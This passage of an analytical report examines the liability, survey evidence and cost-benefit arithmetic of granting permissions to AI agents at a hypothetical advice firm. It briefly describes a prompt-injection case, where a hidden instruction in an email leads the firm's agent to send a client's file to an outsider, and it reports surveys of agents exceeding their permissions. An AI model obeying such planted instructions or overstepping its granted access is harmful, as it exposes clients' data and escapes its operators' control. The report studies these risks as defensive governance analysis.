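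The UK has no equivalent law. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the rules for essential services and extend them to critical suppliers. ICAEW reported in late August that the bill was at committee stage in the House of Lords and that Parliament was expected to pass it by the end of the year. In October, the government considered adding provisions on AI agents. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* says the bill is likely to include AI protections focused on incident reporting. Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* reports only that the government will consider strengthening the bill. Neither report describes an existing duty on firms.

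### Who answers when an agent misuses a record?

Suppose an outsider hides an instruction in an email and the advice firm's agent sends him a client's file. The agent can't be fined or sued, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. The outsider can be held liable if he is found. If he isn't, the regulator and the client will turn first to the firm. According to Security.NL's *Brits NCSC*, the NCSC's advice likewise holds people responsible for the decision to deploy an agent, its access, its safeguards and the consequences.

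In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after he had flown, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages. This was a small claim about false information, and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but a company whose software sent a confidential file would probably have no better argument.

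The advice firm might say instead that it had told the agent never to send files to strangers. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar defence in a 2024 case against the German legal publisher juris, which had kept sending advertising to a lawyer after he objected. The court held that a controller can't escape liability merely by showing that someone under its authority had failed to follow instructions. That case was about people, but a written rule in an agent's prompt probably wouldn't excuse the firm either.

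The firm is not automatically liable for every attack, though. In a 2023 case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the same court held that a successful intrusion doesn't by itself prove that the controller's security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate. The advice firm could therefore use the earlier controls as evidence, showing the judge a token limited to one client, a record of the blocked calls and a rule against new recipients. Without such controls, it might have to explain why it had none.

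Vendors may share the liability. Under the GDPR, a company that handles the data on the firm's behalf is a processor, and it is liable if it breaks its own duties or goes beyond the firm's lawful instructions. If both are at fault for the same harm, the client can claim the full amount from either one, and whichever pays can recover the other's share. A contract can divide the cost differently between the two companies, but it can't take away the client's claim. Several of the summer's incidents happened at the same outside testing company, and Sibenco makes the general point that a firm is still responsible for a function it outsources.

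If an adviser connects a free note-taking agent to her work account, there may be no contract covering the clients' data. The firm would then have to explain why its settings let her connect it, the same question Context.ai raised about Vercel.

It is usually harder to hold the model's developer liable. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. They let individuals claim for injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work, so a company in PocketOS's position couldn't use them to recover the cost of lost business data. If a client's file reached a stranger but remained intact, the rules wouldn't help her either, and her main claim would still be against the advice firm under the GDPR.

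## Are organisations adopting agents faster than their controls mature?

If the advice firm has to defend itself after a leak, only the controls it had at the time will help. Security companies and consultants often claim that businesses are adopting agents faster than they build such controls. Testing this claim requires measuring both adoption and controls at least twice, with the same questions and similar firms. Most surveys measure each only once, and they disagree even about how many firms use agents.

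### Why adoption figures run from 17% to 92%

*Rynek agentów AI rośnie szybciej niż mechanizmy bezpieczeństwa*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that 17% of companies had deployed agents and over 60% planned to within two years. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 92% of executives said their organisation already made moderate or widespread use of agents.

Part of the difference comes from what counts as an agent. Okta defined agents in its survey question as systems that act without human intervention, but its examples included Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot, so a company whose staff use Copilot only to summarise emails could answer yes. Part also comes from the stage of adoption being counted. KPMG reported in September 2026 that 62% of organisations in its US survey were building, testing or deploying agents, so a single trial may be enough to count.

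Surveys also sample different groups. Okta surveyed senior executives, 91% of whom led or oversaw teams responsible for AI. The US Census Bureau samples businesses of every size, most of them small. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that only 17–20% of businesses used AI of any kind between December 2025 and May 2026.

Weighting can change adoption estimates even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares an 18% estimate from the Census Bureau with a 78% estimate from a survey of business executives. The 18% is a share of firms, while the 78% is roughly the share of the workforce at firms that use AI. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, adoption would be 0.9% when counted by firm and 56% when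 weighted by employment.

Allen thinks differences of this kind are the main reason for the gap, but they may explain less than he suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to the Census survey. Weighting the answers by employment raised the adoption rate from 18% to 32%, which accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points. The rest presumably comes from how the surveys worded their questions and who answered them. Allen notes that executives may know more than other respondents about their firm's use of AI, but they may also feel pressure to report it.

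### What surveys have found about controls

Five surveys published in 2026 are especially relevant. The consulting firm Deloitte ran one. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports a survey the non-profit ran for Zenity, which sells security software for agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes in detail a survey that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran for the security company Cequence. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* summarises a 2026 survey by Delinea, an identity-security company. Okta, which also sells identity software, asked about both controls and adoption.

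| Survey | Who answered | Use of agents | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 3,235 leaders involved in their firms' AI programmes, in 24 countries | 74% expect at least moderate use by 2027 | 21% have mature governance of agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | 43% say more than half of employees use agents regularly | 53% say agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes" |
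| EMA for Cequence, from SecureWorld | 202 IT and security leaders | 46% are scaling agents across departments | 94% are confident that agents have no excess access, but 33% limit access to the task |
| Delinea, from Help Net Security | IT and security leaders, and employees (number not given) | Not given | 99.7% have a formal policy, and about 51% check access against policy in real time |
| Okta | 292 executives and 492 office workers, in seven countries | 92% report moderate or widespread use | 34% always apply the same security controls to agents as to people |

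Some of these gaps are smaller than they look. Deloitte's 74% is a forecast for 2027, while its 21% describes the present, so some of the companies without mature governance may hardly use agents yet.

The 94% of EMA respondents who were confident include those who were only "somewhat confident". Since 33% limited their agents to the task, at least 61% were confident without doing so. That minimum falls to 16% if only the 48.5% who were "very confident" are counted. Another 38% of organisations had a weaker control, giving agents broad standing access but reviewing it periodically.

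Estimates of controls vary as widely as estimates of adoption. Nearly all of Delinea's respondents had a policy on the data that AI tools could access, but only 31% of those in the Zenity survey had formally adopted a policy on using agents, according to Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). The two questions are different, and either number could support a headline about governance.

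### How far can these figures be trusted?

Zenity, Cequence, Delinea and Okta all sell products for controlling agents or their access, and Deloitte sells advice. A sponsor can influence a survey's questions and headlines, although that doesn't make the results false. Zenity paid for its survey and helped write the questionnaire, but the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, described scope violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He seems to have counted everyone except the 8% of respondents who said their agents never exceeded their permissions. But 53% chose "occasionally or sometimes", which doesn't mean routinely, and the remaining 39% may include people who didn't know.

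A scope violation can also be trivial. The advice firm's agent exceeds its task if it emails a client's whole file to a stranger, but also if it reads her phone number when it needed only her address. EMA's survey is more useful here because it separates harm from near misses. It found that 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. That includes 29% where this had a measurable effect, such as data exposure or financial loss, and 36% that caught the problem before it did any damage. The 29% is a lot, but it covers everything from a brief disruption to a serious loss.

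Self-reported answers can understate the problem as well as overstate it. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, another account of the EMA survey, reports that 47% of organisations can't reliably list all their agents. A security manager who doesn't know an agent exists can't report its mistakes. Some employees in Delinea's survey had also seen an AI tool access more information than they expected and never told anyone.

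Small samples add uncertainty. Even if EMA had chosen its 202 respondents at random, its 33% figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. People who agree to answer a survey about agent security are probably not a random sample, and nobody knows how much this biases the result.

The Polish enterprise agency PARP and the Jagiellonian University, which have less commercial interest in the issue than the vendors, found a similar gap for simpler tools. According to Rzeczpospolita, they found that 64% of Polish companies used free AI tools, while 38% had a policy on what data employees could enter into them. The vendors are therefore probably right that many organisations use AI without adequate controls, but these figures don't show whether the problem is growing.

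### Have controls fallen further behind?

A few organisations have asked the same questions in more than one survey. KPMG surveys leaders of US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue every quarter, and its figures below come from *AI at Scale* (2026) and *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026). The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) uses a survey that, according to AB magazine, had 804 respondents in 92 countries. IBM publishes an annual study of organisations that have suffered a data breach, and ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) compares the study's last two editions.

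| What respondents reported | Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying agents | KPMG | 11% | 54% |
| Requiring a person to validate agents' output | KPMG | 22% | 63% |
| Assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them | World Economic Forum | 37% | 64% |
| AI governance policy in place | IBM, from ComplexDiscovery | 37% | 32% |
| Strict approval for AI deployments | IBM, from ComplexDiscovery | 45% | 38% |
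| Regular audits for unapproved AI | IBM, from ComplexDiscovery | 34% | 29% |

Whether adoption outpaced controls in KPMG's two rows depends on how growth is measured. Deployment rose by 43 percentage points and human validation by 41, so validation almost kept pace. But deployment grew nearly fivefold and validation nearly threefold, so adoption was well ahead in relative terms.

Neither comparison shows how many firms have poorly controlled agents. Suppose 10% of firms have agents and 2% have agents under good control, and a year later the figures are 50% and 30%. The share of adopters with good control has tripled, from 20% to 60%, but the share of all firms with poorly controlled agents has also risen, from 8% to 20%.

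KPMG's series is also unsteady. Reported deployment fell from 42% to 26% in one quarter of 2025, and KPMG said that leaders had adopted stricter definitions of an agent, so some of the later rise to 54% may also reflect changing definitions. The control figure is uncertain too, since KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), the slides for the same quarter, reports human validation at 57% instead of 63%. Such validation may add little if people approve almost everything they see.

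More recently, the share of leaders in KPMG's survey who felt able to manage AI risk at scale rose from 57% to 73% in one quarter, while deployment rose from 53% to 62%. However, confidence is a poor measure of controls, because far more of EMA's respondents were confident than had limited their agents' access. Several of the controls KPMG reports, such as cost reviews and usage budgets, are meant to limit spending rather than what an agent can access.

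The World Economic Forum's respondents reported better controls, while IBM's reported worse ones. The Forum asked only whether an organisation had a process for assessing AI tools, and a short questionnaire for vendors might qualify, whereas IBM asked about finished policies and specific practices. IBM also studied only organisations that had suffered a breach, with a different, non-random sample each year. Among these organisations, the share with no AI policy fell from 41% to 35%, while the share still writing one rose from 22% to 33%. IBM's results therefore don't show that companies are abandoning controls.

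In IBM (2025), 13% of the organisations reported a breach involving an AI model or application, and a year later IBM found that 21% reported an AI-related security incident. But wider use of AI could produce this increase even if the controls at each company were no worse.

Comparing Okta's 2026 survey with its previous one reveals almost nothing about whether controls are improving, because the question about them changed. In the previous survey, 91% of organisations used agents and 10% had a well-developed strategy for managing non-human identities, such as those of agents. In 2026, 92% used agents and 53% had an established strategy for deploying AI. A strategy for deploying AI isn't a strategy for managing agents' identities, so the 43-point difference is little evidence against the usual claim that adoption is outpacing controls.

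McKinsey's surveys suggest slow improvement. According to *AI Governance Has a Maturity Problem*, a summary of the results, organisations' average score for responsible use of AI rose from 2.0 to 2.3 out of 4 between 2025 and 2026. Such a score is hard to compare with the share of companies that use agents.

Official statistics cover adoption but not controls. The Census Bureau's figure for AI use stayed between 17% and 20% for nearly five months, and TechInformed reports that it reached just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026. This growth is much slower than in KPMG's series, which suggests that the rapid adoption of agents is mainly among large companies.

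The repeated surveys don't establish that controls are maturing more slowly than adoption is growing. Some controls have become more common, while IBM's figures raise the possibility that others have become rarer. There is better evidence that many organisations already running agents lack basic controls.

### Firms that keep agents to reading and drafting

An agent with few permissions needs fewer controls, so a lack of controls matters less if most firms let their agents do little. In IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card*, Agustin Huerta of the technology company Globant says that few organisations give agents much freedom. In his experience, agents only retrieve records, summarise them and draft text.

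This is one executive's impression, but the Census data fit it. Bonney and colleagues found that the most common uses of generative AI at work were writing or editing (85%), searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Two-thirds of the firms that used AI used it only to help with tasks, not to replace or create them. Large companies also set some limits. In KPMG's survey from late 2025, 60% restricted agents' access to sensitive data when no human was overseeing them, and by September 2026, 49% had defined high-risk situations in which AI could not decide alone.

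This is only limited reassurance for the advice firm. An agent that can only read and draft may still be able to open all 20,000 client records, and a thief with its credential could copy them. KPMG's figure is also only 60%, so the other 40% of large companies didn't report such a restriction.

Agents already do more in technical work. According to SecurityInfoWatch, 56% of EMA's respondents used agents on the IT help desk and 38% in software development. In a survey of senior infrastructure and security leaders by Teleport (2026), a company that sells access controls for computer infrastructure, 43% said AI changed their infrastructure without human oversight at least once a month. It is therefore more plausible that adoption is growing faster than controls in large companies and technical teams than in a small business that uses AI to write letters.

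### Do firms that grant more access have more incidents?

In Teleport's survey, 76% of organisations that gave AI systems too much access reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that gave AI only the access its task required. Eleven Market Research carried out the survey in December 2025, with 205 respondents from organisations of at least 500 employees.

The result covers more than agents, because Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure also included compliance automation and tools for detecting incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. The incident figure also includes respondents who only suspected an incident, about two-fifths of the total. Pitts (2026) reports in *2026 Research*, a post on Teleport's blog, that 35% of respondents had a confirmed incident and another 24% only suspected one.

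"Too much access" may also be largely a matter of opinion. In the same survey, 70% of respondents said AI had more access than a person in the same role would get. If these are the organisations that Teleport calls over-privileged, the overall incident rate should be

0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17% ≈ 58%,

which is very close to the 59% that Teleport reports. Most of this group said AI had only slightly more access than a person. On this reading, the group with the 17% rate would contain about 60 organisations, and only about ten of them would have had an incident.

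Pitts concludes that least privilege can cut incident rates by a factor of up to 4.5. Teleport's chief executive, Ev Kontsevoy, also treats access as the cause of incidents in TechRadar's *AI agents are creating a major security blind spot in financial services*. But the survey only shows that broad access and incidents tend to occur together, which could have other explanations.

Companies that use AI heavily probably grant it more access, and they give it more chances to fail. Organisations that were confident in their AI had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest, and Pitts suggests this is because the confident ones had deployed more complex systems. The same could be true of organisations that granted broad access. Hindsight may also affect the answers, because someone whose AI system has just deleted a database is more likely to say that it had too much access.

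Heavy use alone could explain the whole difference only if it were very closely tied to how much access organisations grant. If 80% of heavy users and 15% of light users had an incident regardless of access, Teleport's figures would require about 94% of the over-privileged organisations to be heavy users, but only 3% of the others. A link that strong seems unlikely, although heavy use, hindsight and generally weak security could together account for much of the gap.

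IBM's study found a similar association. In 2026, 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI, while about 60% of all organisations in the study had not applied access controls to their AI models and data. The two measures may not match exactly, and the same doubts about cause apply. A company could provide more convincing evidence by narrowing access for a random half of its agents and comparing incidents between the two halves over the next year.

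Narrower access should still reduce harm, since an agent can't delete a database it can't reach, but the surveys don't show by how much.

### Why controls lag

Broad access makes an agent useful immediately, but narrowing that access takes longer and has no visible benefit when it succeeds. Jordan Mauriello of the technology company SHI told IT Brew that people open permissions to solve a specific problem and then forget to close them.

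Unclear ownership makes this worse. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, only 15% of organisations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Without an owner, nobody is responsible for noticing that an agent no longer needs its access. About 30% of agent pilots in EMA's survey had been paused, discontinued or abandoned, and many kept working credentials. Security staff may also have little say in whether agents are deployed. Chief information or technology officers approved deployments at 54.5% of the organisations in EMA's survey, and security chiefs at only 15.8%. In IBM's study, 19% reported that their governance and security teams worked together on AI.

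Some agents never go through approval. In Okta's survey, 52% of office workers had used AI tools without permission. Of these, 80% said it was easier to use their own accounts, 78% said their team considered it normal, and 57% found the approval process too slow or difficult. Only 6% didn't know they needed approval, so another reminder of the rules would probably achieve little. Faster approval and better official tools are more promising. The share of workers using unapproved tools ranged from 31% in France to 67% in the United States, so unapproved use isn't an inevitable result of having AI at work.

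Old identity systems are another obstacle, because companies designed them for people who join, change jobs occasionally and leave. Kontsevoy says most organisations have more groups and roles than employees. An agent that uses an employee's account can inherit permissions the employee has collected over years. In Delinea's survey, 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Teleport found that 67% of organisations still relied heavily on fixed credentials, such as passwords and long-lived keys, for AI. A company can connect an agent to such a system in an afternoon, but rebuilding the system to issue permissions for each task is a much larger project.

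Competitive pressure encourages companies to go ahead anyway. Kontsevoy describes financial firms that are under pressure to move fast and grant agents wide permissions to make them work. In Delinea's survey, 60% of employees had felt pressured to use AI tools with sensitive information without knowing whether the rules allowed it. Only 2.5% of the organisations in EMA's survey had paused deployment because of risk or governance concerns.

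Even so, 68% of the same organisations had delayed or stopped a particular deployment after a security or governance review, so that small number doesn't mean everyone is ignoring the risks. EMA treats the delays and cancellations as a sign that governance comes too late. Discovering just before launch that an agent needs fewer permissions is expensive, but less so than discovering it after a breach.

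## How can an organisation decide where to stop?

The advice firm can avoid an expensive late cancellation by working out what each permission is worth before building anything that depends on it. It has to assess permissions separately, because an agent that saves a lot of money overall can still hold a permission that costs more than it saves.

### The calculation

The value of one added permission over a year is

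S − E − (p₁L₁ − p₀L₀) − K, where:

- S is the labour saved, which is the number of requests the permission helps with, times the minutes saved on each, times the cost of a minute of staff time.
- E is the extra expected loss from errors, which is the number of additional mistakes times the average cost of one.
- p₀ and p₁ are the chances that somebody takes over the agent or steals its credential during the year, without and with the permission.
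- L₀ and L₁ are the losses that would follow in each case.
- K is the cost of the controls the permission needs, including staff time for approvals.

The firm can estimate S and K fairly well, but it will rarely know the chance of compromise. It can get around this by asking how high the chance would have to be before the permission lost money. If the permission doesn't affect the chance itself, this break-even probability is

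(S − E − K) / (L₁ − L₀).

Permissions can be far more dangerous together than apart, so the firm has to work out L₁ for the agent's whole set of permissions, not just the new one.

### Three permissions at the advice firm

The firm handles 125,000 requests a year, or 500 on each of 250 working days. Assume an hour of staff time costs $50, which is more than the $30 used earlier because it includes overheads such as office space. These inputs, like the others in the table, are invented.

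| | Read all records | Change non-financial fields | Start payments, with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests it helps with | 12,500 (10%) | 50,000 (40%) | 2,500 (2%) |
| Time saved on each | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Labour saved | $10,417 | $125,000 | $8,333 |
| Expected loss from errors | $0 | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Cost of controls | $0 | $4,167 | $2,083 |
| Left to cover compromise | $10,417 | $110,833 | $3,750 |

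**Reading all records** helps when a request involves a second file, for example when a wife reports that she and her husband have moved house. Suppose a compromise would expose 20,000 records with this permission and 200 without it. At $160 a record, the extra 19,800 records would cost the firm about $3.17 million. Dividing $10,417 by that amount gives a break-even probability of about 0.33% a year, or one compromise in roughly 300 years.

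Even the $10,417 is probably too high. It represents 208 hours saved in scattered minutes, which are worth money only if the firm can use them for something else. The firm also has a better option, a second token for clients who share an address. If this kept 80% of the saving and cost $3,000 a year to run, it would be worth about $5,300 and expose hardly any more records. It would be worth more than the wider permission whenever the yearly chance of compromise was above 0.16%.

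**Changing non-financial fields** is worth far more. The figures in the table are based on an assumed 250 errors a year, costing $40 each, and a daily check of 20 finished requests. Errors would have to rise to about 3,000 a year, or 6% of all changes, to cancel the saving.

**Letting the agent start payments** without approval would save $8,333 but lose $25,000 if the agent made one unrecoverable error of that size a year. A one-minute approval for each payment costs $2,083. If approval prevents 90% of the loss, the firm saves $3,750 overall.

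That 90% is optimistic, and the permission is only worth having if the approval stops at least 75% of the loss. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people with the best display refused about 76% of unsafe requests. At that rate, the advice firm would gain about $200. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which would leave the firm losing over $15,000 a year.

A limit on the size of each payment may work better. Suppose the agent can start payments of up to $1,000 without approval, which covers half of the requests, and employees handle the rest. The labour saved falls to $4,167, but with half as many payments the expected loss from errors is at most $500. The firm gains nearly as much as it would with approvals and no longer depends on an employee's attention. The firm would also need a daily limit, or an attacker could start many small payments.

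### How much would a breach cost?

The $160 is the average cost per customer record in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. It comes from breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records, so it can reasonably apply to a breach of 20,000 records but not to one of 200, which would still need investigators and lawyers. But even if the 200-record breach cost $357,000 instead of $32,000, the break-even probability would rise only from 0.33% to 0.37%.

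The number of records in a breach is also a poor guide to its cost. ISACA's *The True Cost of a Data Breach* reports that a price per record explained only 13% of the variation in costs in 2013 and 2% in 2014. The Cyentia Institute's *Exaggeration per record* tested a flat price per record on incidents within the size range of IBM's study. The estimate had a 74% chance of being wrong by at least 100% and a 37% chance of being wrong by a factor of ten or more.

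The firm should therefore try several estimates, as in the next table, which covers reading all records. Two of the figures come from the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which uses a large database of publicly reported incidents, and another comes from IBM (2026). Only the per-record estimate accounts for what a breach would have cost with narrow access.

| Estimate of the extra loss | Amount | Break-even chance per year |
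|---|---|---|
| Median incident at a firm with revenue under $100 million (Cyentia) | $357,000 | 2.9% |
| 19,800 records at $160 (IBM, 2025) | $3.17 million | 0.33% |
| Average breach in financial services (IBM, 2026) | $6.3 million | 0.17% |
| 95th percentile at a firm with revenue under $100 million (Cyentia) | $9.1 million | 0.11% |

The highest break-even is about 25 times the lowest. The two largest losses would be unusual for a small firm. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), only 0.7% of insurance claims from companies with revenue below $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 24% of those from larger companies. But these claims cover many kinds of incident, and the theft of a whole client list is probably worse than most. Cyentia's figures also tend to leave out indirect losses, such as damage to a firm's reputation.

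Attacks on AI systems may be more expensive than the typical small-firm incident. *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026) puts the average cost of breaches involving prompt injection at $5.89 million. That average covers only organisations that suffered such a breach, so it doesn't help the firm estimate how likely one is.

The result also depends on how quickly the firm notices an intruder. At about 63 requests an hour, a thief who copied every short-lived token would collect 200 records in just over three hours. In ten working days he could collect 5,000, and the break-even for reading all records would rise to 0.43% because narrow access would prevent less of the loss. After 40 working days, he might have the whole list. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the average time to identify and contain a breach as 247 days,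 so narrow tokens need good monitoring to prevent as much loss as the calculation suggests.

### When nobody knows the probability

Public data can at least show whether 0.33% is a high or low bar. Cyentia estimates that a typical financial firm has a 6.8% chance of at least one security incident a year, compared with 9.3% for firms in general. The estimates are deliberately cautious because they count only organisations that already appear in the incident database. They also include incidents unrelated to agents, such as ransomware.

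Still, 0.33% is only about a twentieth of 6.8%. If the agent's access added one theft of the whole client list for every 20 incidents that financial firms already have, granting the permission would lose money. Nobody can show that the true figure is that high or confidently say that it is lower, and Teleport's correlation between broad access and incidents doesn't settle the question.

The firm can't learn from its own experience, within any useful time, whether the yearly chance of a compromise is low enough. After n independent years without one, it can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance is below about 3/n. To be that confident that the chance is below 0.33%, it would need about 910 years without a compromise.

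The firm can still decide by checking how wrong its estimates could be before a permission stops being worthwhile. Permission to change fields remains worthwhile even if errors are 12 times as common as the firm expects. Permission to read all records stops being worthwhile at a probability that the firm can't rule out. A cautious firm would grant a permission only if it were still worthwhile under pessimistic estimates.

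The manager who wants the permission should not choose those inputs. Once the manager knows that the break-even is 0.33%, it is tempting to estimate the real chance at about 0.2%. The firm can reduce this temptation by having somebody else write down a range before anyone calculates the break-even.

### Losses the firm couldn't survive

An expected loss can be small even when the loss itself would bankrupt the firm, because the probability is small. If the chance of compromise is 0.1% a year, the expected extra loss from letting the agent read all records is $3,168, and the permission appears to be worth over $7,200. But a firm with only $2 million to draw on would be accepting a one-in-1,000 chance of bankruptcy each year to save 208 hours of work.

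Losses of this size are uncommon, but they make up much of the total. In Cyentia's data for 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000, but a few very large losses raised the mean to $14 million. The top 5% of losses exceeded the victim's annual revenue. A firm that plans for the median loss will therefore underestimate its expected loss, and even planning for the mean may not be enough for it to survive one of the largest losses.

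The firm should decide how much it could lose and still stay in business, then reject any permission that could cost more, unless it can limit the loss or insure against it. This rule is also fairer to outsiders than a calculation that counts only the owners' losses. The owners of a limited company generally can't lose more than they have invested in it, so if a $3.17 million breach bankrupts a company with $2 million, its clients and creditors bear the other $1.17 million, which that calculation would leave out.

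### The same mistake thousands of times

The estimate of 250 errors a year assumes that the agent makes them one at a time. If it misreads an instruction and gets every change wrong, it will make 200 errors a day. If employees take five days to notice, correcting the 1,000 errors at $40 each will cost $40,000, four times what the firm had allowed for the whole year, although the permission would still be worth having.

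The damage would be much worse if the agent had standing access and worked through the whole client list overnight. Correcting 20,000 records would cost $800,000, more than seven years of the permission's net value. An alert that paused the agent after 100 changes would limit the cost to $4,000. If the firm put the chance of such an episode at 5% a year, the alert would be worth nearly $40,000 a year.

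The same method can show how much a control is worth. Daily checks take employees 83 hours a year, which costs the firm $4,167. Before cutting them to save that time, the firm can work out how often the checks would have to catch a spreading error to justify their cost. If each catch saved one day of repeated mistakes, or $8,000, about one catch every two years would be enough.

### Losses that fall on clients

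IBM's $160 covers what a breach costs the organisation, including investigations, notifications, fines and lost customers. It includes some services for victims, such as credit monitoring, but not the time they spend securing their accounts or the money they lose to fraud. Suppose each client spends two hours securing their accounts, worth $25 an hour, and one client in 100 loses $2,000 to fraud. The average loss to clients is then $70 a record. Adding it to the firm's $160 lowers the break-even probability from 0.33% to 0.23%.

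An average also hides the clients who have most to lose. One of the firm's clients may have moved to escape a violent former husband, and disclosing her new address could put her in danger. The firm can't put a sensible price on that danger, but it can prevent an agent working on someone else's request from accessing her address.

The clients who bear these losses also get little of the benefit. Letting the agent read all records saves the firm 52 cents per client a year. Even if the firm passed on the whole saving, few clients would probably agree to leave their files permanently open to an AI agent for that amount. Data-protection law may let clients recover some of their losses, but the firm should count those losses whether or not it expects to pay them. Otherwise a permission can look profitable only because the firm has left out the losses that fall on clients.

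### Can the firm insure against it?

Insurance would let the firm exchange a rare large loss for a regular premium. In the calculation, the extra premium adds to K and the insurer's payment reduces L₁. But if the premium stays the same however much the agent can access, each new permission will look almost free. The firm should therefore also calculate the result without insurance, since the policy doesn't make a breach less likely or restore anyone's privacy.

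A premium that did vary with the agent's access would help the advice firm decide how much access to grant. An insurer with 10,000 similar customers could learn more about a rare event in one year than the firm could in centuries. If the insurer charged over $10,417 a year extra to cover an agent that could read every record, the firm would have a good reason to refuse that access.

Insurers may not be able to offer such a price yet. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's review of the market, says they are reducing their cover for AI partly because they find its losses difficult to model. Until recently, many policies covered AI implicitly because they didn't mention it. That is changing, and the terms now differ by type of policy:

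- **Cyber insurance** is the most stable. Many insurers still treat AI as part of familiar risks such as data breaches and unauthorised access.
- **Professional and technology liability insurance** is less certain. Some insurers exclude errors or decisions by AI, while others cover only the kinds of loss they list.
- **Management liability insurance**, which covers claims against directors, among others, sometimes has an "absolute" exclusion for any claim that arises from the use of AI.
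- **General liability insurance** may now have an exclusion for injury or damage caused by generative AI. The industry body that writes standard policy terms in the United States introduced it in January 2026.

US state regulators are approving insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Some of the changes are easy to miss, because an insurer can narrow a definition without adding anything called an AI exclusion.

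The advice firm may therefore have very different cover for two losses of the same size. If a thief steals the agent's credential and copies the client list, the firm has a fairly ordinary cyber claim. If the agent sends $25,000 to the wrong account with no attacker involved, the firm's cyber insurer may say there was no security incident, and its professional liability insurer may point to an AI exclusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* recommends asking the insurer about this second situation and checking whether the policy has a lower limit for AI losses. It also notes that insurers' wording for AI is only in its second year and remains untested.

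Until the firm has written confirmation that its insurance covers the agent's own mistakes, it should treat them as uninsured. This matters most for payments, where one error can cancel several years of savings.

### Fixed limits or autonomy in stages?

A firm could avoid these calculations by deciding that its agent will never have certain permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, for example, advise against ever giving agents broad access to sensitive data. A fixed limit doesn't depend on a guess about probability, and a manager can't get around it with optimistic numbers. Software can enforce it, an auditor can check it, and the firm can explain it to clients in one sentence. It can also prevent attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

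But a limit in the wrong place can be very expensive. If the advice firm banned its agent from changing any client record, it would give up about $110,000 a year to prevent mistakes that its staff can mostly reverse.

The firm could instead widen the agent's autonomy in stages. An employee might approve every address change at first, then check only a sample once the error rate proved low. This would let the firm replace its guesses with measurements of its own agent's work. It might also find that a permission is safer than it feared, which it would never learn by withholding it.

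How well this works depends on how often the harm would show up. The table shows how long a perfect record the firm would need to be 95% confident that a permission was better than break-even.

| Permission | Break-even | Perfect record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Change non-financial fields | Errors in 6% of changes | About 50 changes, or two hours |
| Start payments without approval | One $25,000 error in 7,500 payments | 22,500 payments, or nine years |
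| Read all records | 0.33% chance of compromise a year | About 910 years |

Two hours is too short to see unusual requests, but a week would cover 1,000 changes. Checking them all at one minute each would cost only $833, and if employees found five errors, the firm could be confident that the true rate was well below 6%. A week or even a year without trouble would be almost no evidence that letting the agent read all records is safe. Waiting nine years for payments is hardly more practical, since the firm will have replaced the model several times by then.

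Granting autonomy in stages works for permissions whose errors are frequent, minor and easy to notice, but permissions that could cause a rare disaster are better suited to fixed limits. Stages are also risky without such limits, because each month without problems makes the next permission easier to justify, and after two years the agent may have access that nobody would have approved at the start. The advice firm can prevent this by deciding in advance what the last stage is. It might eventually let the agent change contact details with only a sample check, but never let it read all records or pay an account that isn't already on the client's file.

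Parkinson and colleagues' elastic least privilege similarly bars an agent from ever holding certain combinations of permissions, but lets it borrow permissions within that limit. They trace the idea of budgeting access to a 2004 report for the US intelligence community, which suggested measuring access in risk tokens. One token would represent the risk of giving an average person with a "Secret" clearance access to one electronic document for one day. Later designers of such systems for employees found it difficult to decide how much of the budget each task should use, and worried that people would use up their remaining budget before it expired.

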